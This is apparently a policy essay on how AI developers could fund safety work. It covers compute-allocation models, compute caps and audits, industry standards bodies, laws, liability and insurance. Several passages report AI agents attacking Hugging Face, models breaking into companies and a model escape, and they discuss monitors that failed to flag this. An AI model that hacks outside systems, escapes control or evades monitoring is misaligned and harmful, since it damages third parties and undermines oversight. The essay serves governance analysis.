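If a company wants more computing power for safety, it can devote less to serving customers or slow its capability research. Gan compares these options in a model with one developer. The model uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of three racing companies, which ends when AI surpasses the top human experts. The developer's stock of chips doubles every six months. At full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI is again 75 percent.

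Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it. Halving the research share therefore leaves research about 71 percent as fast at first. It delays the end by 4.1 months, because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. For safety research, the formula is

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

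Half of the learning about safety happens without dedicated chips, for example when staff study models already in use. Raising the share of chips dedicated to safety from 5 to 15 percent speeds up this learning by about 37 percent. The knowledge accumulates, and each addition to it cuts all later danger by the same proportion.

Customers' benefit also grows with the square root of the computing power they receive, so the first chips they lose matter least. Gan lets them lose at most 11.5 percent of the benefit they would otherwise have had during the 18 months. That allows a cut of about 22 percent in their computing power (1 − 0.885²), which lowers their share to 35.2 percent and raises the safety share to 14.8 percent.

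| How the developer divides its chips | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up the same share throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up more at first and less later | 50% | More than a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount in total in the last two rows. Early safety research works better because it reduces the danger for the rest of the period. It also uses fewer chips, because a third of the developer's stock is a much smaller number early on than 18 months later, when the developer has eight times as many.

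If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. Gan adds up the danger over time and calculates the chance of survival as e^(−total danger). The extra safety research removes about half of the total danger in both cases, reducing it from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

Taking chips for safety work from capability research also gives people more time to learn before each new level of ability arrives. In Gan's baseline, a chip taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the 18-month period, after which the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers. If customers could use nearly all of these chips at once, they would lose a lot by waiting, and it is better to take the safety chips from them during the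 18 months. They would lose little if they couldn't use any of the chips, and the developer should then take some from capability research too. The two options break even when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the computing power.

### How far to trust the numbers

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers the 18 months and the 75 percent purely "for the sake of example". Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is less productive than this, the same chips will reduce the risk less.

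The model also assumes that

- the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts,
- safety research doesn't speed up capability research,
- a regulator can see how the developer uses its chips and enforce the division, and
- rivals matter only through a 12-month limit on delays.

The first assumption is especially important because, in a variant where danger continues afterwards, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99 percent even with extra safety research. The model is therefore better for comparing where to find chips than for predicting how safe anyone would be.

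Even that comparison depends on the share of chips that capability research starts with. If it is more than 64 percent, slowing the research is the cheaper choice, however many chips customers could use later. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers, a research share of 60 percent. The figure of at least 73 percent for 2026 would put the company above the 64 percent threshold. From these figures, Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety chips by slowing capability research, not by taking them from customers. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be below 64 percent.

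Gan's developer does not seek profit. A real one would dislike both giving customers less computing power and slowing its research. If Anthropic gave paying customers 22 percent less computing power and kept its prices, it would lose roughly $3.6 billion in revenue in a quarter like the third of 2026. It might recover part of this by raising prices, since customers already want more than it can supply. Slowing research would not reduce revenue at first, but it could let a rival get ahead, which a company acting alone has good reason to fear most.

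### Models that only the staff use

Customers complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, and a few check whether dangerous requests get through. Nobody outside the company does either for a model used only internally. Safeguards on internal models still use computing power and slow researchers down, but they don't help the company sell anything.

A company may make more money by keeping a model internal than by releasing it. Suppose a new model would earn $300 million from customers but cost $200 million in testing, filters and support. If only the staff used it, the faster research would be worth $150 million and security would cost $20 million. The company would gain $100 million from releasing the model and $130 million from keeping it internal. If it keeps the model internal, customers lose a useful product, while the public still faces whatever danger the model creates inside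 the company.

Anthropic has at least one model of this kind, though perhaps for different reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a model from the company's August report that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and for internal use only. He suspects that Anthropic built it mainly to help its own researchers and left out some of the general skills that customers would want.

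Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, argues that developers often run their strongest models with important safeguards off. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he didn't name any. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that its models ran without the public versions' monitoring and filters when they broke into three companies.

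Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. They then need other protection, such as a sealed network and someone watching what the model does. But OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' behaviour, and Anthropic wasn't using its usual monitoring.

Safeguards can also be missing in places that neither customers nor managers think about. Developers pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's platforms for this work had lacked the filters, and that Anthropic hadn't considered the platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February. It later raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a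 flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. They had access for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed both problems, which paying customers would have had no reason to notice.

Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their strongest models can ever be safe to release, as Mills reported in November. Keeping such a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but a misaligned model could do great damage while working on the company's own computers.

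A sabotaged research project or a stolen model is an immediate loss to the company. Because the company may suffer much of the damage itself, it has a stronger motive to prevent such harm than to prevent misuse by strangers. But this motive works only if managers take the danger seriously before something goes wrong.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's managers paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company was overhauling its research and training systems at the same time. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a shift of resources towards safety.

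OpenAI spent part of the money on monitoring its models. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, writes that the new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated the overhead at 20 percent, so $100 million of such work would need another $20 million of computing power.

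OpenAI hasn't published what the pause cost. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $960 million a week. If the paused work normally used a tenth of that, two weeks of that computing would be worth about $190 million. Using the chips for other work would have reduced the loss, but the delay to later models might have cost far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

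The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's finances. Liu cites reports that its revenue rose 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. A company under that pressure would not normally choose to slow down, so the pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI will accept some costs for safety.

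Liu quotes online critics who wondered whether companies might start using safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can hardly tell, since they see neither the run's results nor the tests said to justify stopping it. In this case, though, a real attack gave OpenAI an obvious reason to act. According to Gioino, OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape. The second pause suggests that the company was willing to repeat the sacrifice, but also that its first improvements hadn't been enough.

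### The employees' letter

In the summer of 2026, before the first pause, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, the signers asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories have some power, because good researchers are expensive to replace. Staff also know which safeguards are missing, so they can object before a model causes harm. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in September, weeks after the letter. He may have been responding to his employees, or he may already have agreed with them.

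But the letter's signers made their request to the government. They didn't ask employers for a fixed share of chips or tell them to stop a particular training run. That makes sense for people who fear their company would lose a race by slowing down alone, but it also means a manager could support the letter without moving any chips to safety. Many employees also own shares, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money. After OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, some of their colleagues may be more willing to sign a letter with a thousand others than to challenge their own manager over a release.

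## Arrangements that could secure the funding

Employees who want safer AI have asked the government for help, but companies, courts, insurers and foundations can also get last-mile safety work funded. The table lists six arrangements and the reason for underfunding each addresses.

| Arrangement | Why developers spend too little | Who pays | Who checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Outsiders can't see or reward care | The developer | Journalists, evaluators | The company reinterprets or drops it |
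| Compute quota or cap | Capability research outbids safety for chips | The developer | An auditor who reads its logs | Relabelled work, hidden chips |
| Joint action | Rivals may be hasty | The companies that join | A shared body | Some companies stay out, antitrust law |
| Legal duty | Rivals may be hasty, outsiders suffer the harm | Every developer the law covers | A regulator | Vague terms, small fines |
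| Liability and insurance | Outsiders suffer the harm | The developer and its insurer | Courts, insurers | Missing proof, losses too large to pay |
| Public or charitable money | Nobody can charge for the benefit | Taxpayers, donors | The funder | It replaces the company's own money |

### Google's promises and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can make a promise without waiting for a law, which suits a developer that already wants to do the work and would like customers, recruits and rivals to know. But outsiders can't hold a company to a vague promise, as a dispute over Google's reporting showed in 2025.

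In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google also promised to be open about how it assesses and reduces severe risks.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, to the public without publishing a model card, a report much like a system card. Google called the release "experimental" and said the card would come later. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Critics complained that the card contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google later published more detail. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

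Neither promise defined a release clearly enough to settle whether an experimental one counted. The Seoul text also set no deadline for reports and let companies withhold some commercially sensitive information. Google eventually published its report, so the promises may have had some effect. But people used the model for three weeks without the report, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether Google had broken its promises. Writing up finished tests costs very little compared with training a model, and companies will probably be even more tempted to read a promise loosely when keeping it is expensive.

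A better promise would specify what the company will do, by when, and who decides whether it has done it. For example, a company could promise to publish its test results before more than 1,000 outsiders can use a model, whatever it calls the release. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had an exact number but no schedule or auditor. A company can also drop even a precise promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

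The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has similar weaknesses. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, the companies will have tried out the rules before they become law.

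### Quotas and caps on computing power

A quota reserves a minimum share of a company's computing power for safety, while a cap limits the share that goes to capability research. Both address the competition for chips inside a company, and their main drawback for the developer is slower research.

Companies may find it easier to promise a large share of their compute for later than to give up chips today. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for devoting 25 percent of compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of construction costs. To set the threshold, the post compares the $700 billion in damage from the worst nuclear disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency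 exchange Binance. If danger doubles with every 5 points, AI would reach the nuclear figure about 36 points above Astra, or at 205. The post describes this calculation as heavily simplified.

Waiting until the need is clear isn't necessarily wise, though. Gan compared rules that fix constant shares and found that committing before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

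Dean and Larsen (2026) favour a cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. The next table shows their sample allocation before and after a cut in capability research. The numbers don't describe any real company.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
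| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the second row as capability work too, so the total falls from 66 to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers and 14 to filters and other research. But a cap alone wouldn't produce this split, because a company that cared only about profit could give all 46 points to customers.

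The cap would still reduce what the company gives up to do safety research. The company could no longer use an extra chip for capability research, which Anthropic seems to value above sales, so using it for safety would mean giving up only sales. To guarantee money for safety, a rule would also need to set a minimum share for it. According to Gan, an earlier AI Futures Project plan included minimum shares for both customers and safety research.

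### What an auditor would check

Quotas and caps need reliable figures. Dean and Larsen call their system for producing them "verified compute allocation disclosures". It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. For research jobs, it also records the code, the data and any AI agents involved.
2. People and AI systems classify each job as capability work or something else. They convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how much capacity stood idle.
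3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would catch large deceptions more easily than small ones, because larger projects are more likely to appear in it. If a tenth of the computing power labelled as other work went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. To detect the deception, someone would also have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

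Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor must check that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that there are no hidden chips. A developer could also get around the limits by having another company's model do its research.

Customers' privacy makes checking harder. Some customers' contracts forbid keeping transcripts, so the logs would contain none for them, and a company could try to disguise its own research as those customers' traffic.

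Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error at about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than a 15 percent cap would allow.

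Better technical tools might help, but David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools for checking compliance with an international treaty aren't ready to use. For now, audits would have to rely largely on company records and on people who know how to read them.

### Relabelling research as safety

An AI agent trained to find mistakes in other agents' code could help monitor dangerous behaviour, but it could also help its developer build better coding agents. The developer would therefore want to classify the work as safety research if it had to meet a safety quota, and as anything other than capability research if its capability research were capped.

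Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities at all towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies change or reframe their projects to avoid it. They exempt activities that use little computing power and some narrowly defined safety work.

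A strict definition would discourage some useful safety work. The alignment training that produced InstructGPT also made the model much more useful, so it would presumably count towards the cap. Under a tight cap, such training would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same few chips, while filters and monitoring would be exempt. This drawback may be acceptable, since companies already have good reasons to pay for alignment that improves their products.

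In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a cut from 66 to 15 percent would initially slow research to about 48 percent of its previous speed.

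Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to put more durable rules in place. The delay would also give safety researchers more time, though somebody would still have to pay them.

### Companies acting together

A company that fears losing ground to its rivals can promise to be careful if they are too. It could say, for example, "We will spend 10 percent of our research computing power on safety once three named rivals do the same and an auditor confirms it." The company would give up nothing if the rivals refused, and all four companies would gain if they accepted, as both developers do in the invented game when both are careful.

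A company's promise to act only if others do fails if every company waits for the others or if the condition is too hard to meet. If the condition covers the whole industry, the least willing developer can block everyone, so it is better to name a few rivals. The companies also need a way to check on each other. Larsen and Dean argue that verified disclosures could let competitors trust a company that says it has slowed down.

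Companies can also share the cost of research. Suppose a better filter would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five companies. None of them would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay $6 million and gain a net $14 million. Each would gain more if the other four paid, so the group needs a contract or a membership fee to make all five contribute. Sharing works best for methods that suit many models. Every company still has to install the filter itself.

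### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

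*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies at first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they later decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

A voluntary body for AI developers would lack much of what gives FINRA its power. The law requires most American brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. It is funded by its members' fees, can fine or expel them, and is supervised by a government agency. An expelled broker loses most of its business, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and go on selling its models.

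Meta might never join the proposed standards body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She would also require companies to fix the faults that testers find.

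A voluntary body could still help. If every member had to allow six weeks for tests, none would fall behind another member by waiting. Customers and insurers could also insist on the body's approval, which would give companies a reason to stay in it.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may break American or European antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. Good intentions are not always a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would make structures less safe.

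Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors, because companies can use it to avoid improving their products. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly use a joint safety standard to agree that none of them will do more than it requires.

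Antitrust law allows some kinds of cooperation. American companies can do joint research and register it with the government, which limits the damages they might owe. They can generally lobby together for a law. A company can also decide by itself to follow a public standard. An agreement among the leading developers to delay their next models for six months would be much legally riskier, so they would probably want the government's approval first. A law that required the delay would remove most of that risk.

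### What California and the EU already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must

- publish a safety framework and follow it,
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model,
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and
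- regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models that it uses internally.

California's law makes some promises enforceable by letting the state fine a company for breaking its own framework. But it doesn't set a minimum budget for safety or require an outside audit, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

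SB 53 might have settled the Gemini dispute, though perhaps not entirely, because it doesn't count a model as deployed if outsiders get access mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A company could argue that this exception covers an experimental release, but the argument would be weak if thousands of customers were using the model for their ordinary work.

The EU's AI Act requires more last-mile work. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls for safety frameworks, model reports and, in many cases, independent evaluators. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $16.8 billion a quarter, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which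 is large enough to justify extensive testing.

What the duties require still depends on how people interpret them. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the reporting duty may be part of the reason. A company has less reason to pay for preventing incidents if it can stay silent about them.

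Laws can also go out of date quickly, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a stronger law:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
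3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government would pace the frontier of AI.

For the last principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In September he had also suggested limiting the computing power that goes to capability research. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, he now prefers these capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap on computing power only slows them down.

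Thresholds have a clear advantage over caps for funding last-mile work, because only thresholds reward spending on safeguards with earlier approval. If a blocked model would earn its developer $840 million a quarter, the developer would gladly spend $150 million on safeguards to get it approved three months sooner.

But somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that regulators can do so without contested judgements, given the current state of risk assessment. If officials can't tell a safe model from one that only does well on tests, companies will pay for whatever passes the tests. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers caps, which don't depend on such judgements.

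Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but wants a longer one. The group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. In its August plan, the group had suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

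Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period unilaterally. Lifland says this would delay full automation by about two weeks if a company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimates that holding back a large training run for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

The biggest disagreement is over how long it would take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Amodei also supports talks with China, but he rejects a pause and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right, even a well-funded American company can't do enough last-mile work in the time available.

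### Do the leaders want rules that hurt their rivals?

Large companies can use regulation to keep out smaller ones. If a law costs each developer $20 million a year, it takes about 0.03 percent of revenue from a company that earns $67 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. The leading company may then support the law because it hurts its rivals more.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, adds that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

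Some of Amodei's proposals suit his company. He wants to keep export controls, which make it harder for Chinese rivals to get chips. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained a draft bill by Anthropic in October that would let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company with strong safeguards might expect to pass such a test easily. But these thresholds are not unusual, since SB 53 uses almost the same ones to define a catastrophic risk.

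The waiting period would hurt the leading company most. It would apply only to models much more capable than existing ones, so it would slow the leader while others caught up. A cap on the percentage of chips a company can use for research would help the followers less, because a leader with ten times as many chips as a smaller rival could still use ten times as many for research.

A rule proposed by a company can be judged by whether it would bind that company, whether it exempts smaller developers, and whether people with nothing to sell support it. These tests are a better guide than the company's motives, because companies that oppose regulation have interests too. Mandatory evaluators do fairly well on these tests. Lifland's group, which doesn't sell AI models and usually wants stricter rules than Anthropic does, supports them. A legislature can adopt the useful parts of a company's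 proposal without letting the company choose the thresholds.

### Liability

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, because they must pay for it if it happens. The strength of this incentive depends as much on the liability rule as on the amount owed. Strict liability makes a developer pay even if it was careful, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care.

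In the earlier worked example, the developer could spend $150 million to cut the risk of a $10 billion disaster from 5 to 1 percent. If it had to bear the whole loss whether or not it did this safety work, it wouldn't release even the safer model. If a court instead made it pay only when it had skipped the work, it would earn $50 million (200 − 150) by doing the work and expect to lose $300 million (200 − 500) by releasing the model without it. It would do the work and release the model, and society would gain $50 million.

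A negligence rule requires the court to know what reasonable care is. Judges may look at what other developers do, which is a poor standard if they all do too little. But American courts can demand more care than is customary in an industry. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

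The developer also needs enough money to pay damages. In the example, the negligence rule works only if the developer could lose more than $3 billion, because 5 percent of that equals the cost of the safety work. A company worth $1 billion would still skip the work. No amount of money is enough for the worst outcomes, since nobody could sue after human extinction.

Victims may also be unable to prove which model the criminals used, especially if they used several. The best evidence may be in the developer's logs. The developer can argue that the criminals are to blame. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, a developer expects to pay $20 million for every $100 million of harm. Courts could multiply the damages by five, but the award could then exceed what the company owns.

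According to Parekh, Amodei doesn't want compliance with safety rules to protect companies from lawsuits. That is sensible, because a company that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the legal minimum has little reason to do more.

### Insurance

Insurance can make a developer pay for part of the risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law required the developer in the example to carry $4 billion of cover. If the premium equaled the insurer's expected payout, it would be $200 million for the model with a 5 percent risk and $40 million for the one with a 1 percent risk. The safety work would save $160 million in premiums and cost $150 million, so the developer would do it and keep a profit of $10 million (200 − 40 − 150).

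Insurers can also act as private regulators by inspecting companies, demanding precautions and refusing to cover reckless ones. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers sometimes do this better than the government. In 2022 Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more sceptical, because competitors may use the results when an insurer pays for research into a danger, and an insurer may earn more by excluding a risk than by reducing it.

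AI risk is especially hard to price because insurers rely on past losses, and there are few useful records of catastrophes caused by AI. If an insurer can't tell a developer with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe from one with a 5 percent risk, it will charge both the same, and the safer developer's precautions won't lower its premium.

Insurers also need many independent risks, so that premiums from all customers can cover the claims of the few who suffer losses. But a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of insured companies on the same day. A catastrophe could also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, as Anthropic warned in the filing that Nolan described.

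The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, which brings the total available to around $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

If five AI developers each agreed to contribute up to $5 billion, they would have up to $25 billion between them. They would also have a reason that they lack under ordinary competition to press their hastiest rival to test its models. But $25 billion would cover only 2.5 percent of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster, so governments would still need rules to prevent the largest losses.

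### Public and charitable money

Taxpayers and donors can pay for work that benefits everyone but earns nobody a profit, such as alignment research at universities, repairs to open-source software, and evaluations by people who don't depend on the companies they judge. In July 2025, for example, AISI announced a £15 million fund for outside alignment research. Outside money also eases the hold-up problem. If a foundation pays the $6 million it costs to develop a method, the researchers don't have to recover that money from the developer, though the developer can still refuse to use the method.

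A funder could go further and pay the developer to use the safeguard. In the worked example, the developer earned $30 million more by skipping last-mile work. A subsidy of $31 million would make doing the work more profitable and change the result for society from a loss of $200 million to a gain of $50 million. A tax break or a prize for installing the safeguard would have the same effect. IFP, a think tank, has proposed incentives to move resources away from automated AI research if it crosses a risk threshold. Some of those resources would go towards spreading the benefits of existing AI.

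The funder has to know that the developer wouldn't have done the work anyway. If a foundation gives a developer $100 million for safety, and the developer cuts its own safety budget by $80 million, the foundation has bought only $20 million of extra work. The other $80 million has in effect paid for whatever the developer does with the money it saved, which could be capability research. A developer that hopes for a grant also has a reason to spend less on safety beforehand and to exaggerate its costs.

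Funders can reduce the risk that their grants replace a company's own spending by requiring the company to maintain that spending and checking it through audited disclosures. They can also fund work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as repairs to other people's software, because those grants replace little or no company money.

Funding only research that outsiders can do alone has its own risk, because a new alignment method can bring a model into the dangerous valley. A foundation that pays for such a method should therefore also set aside money for outside testing, and ask developers before the work starts what they would need to use the method.
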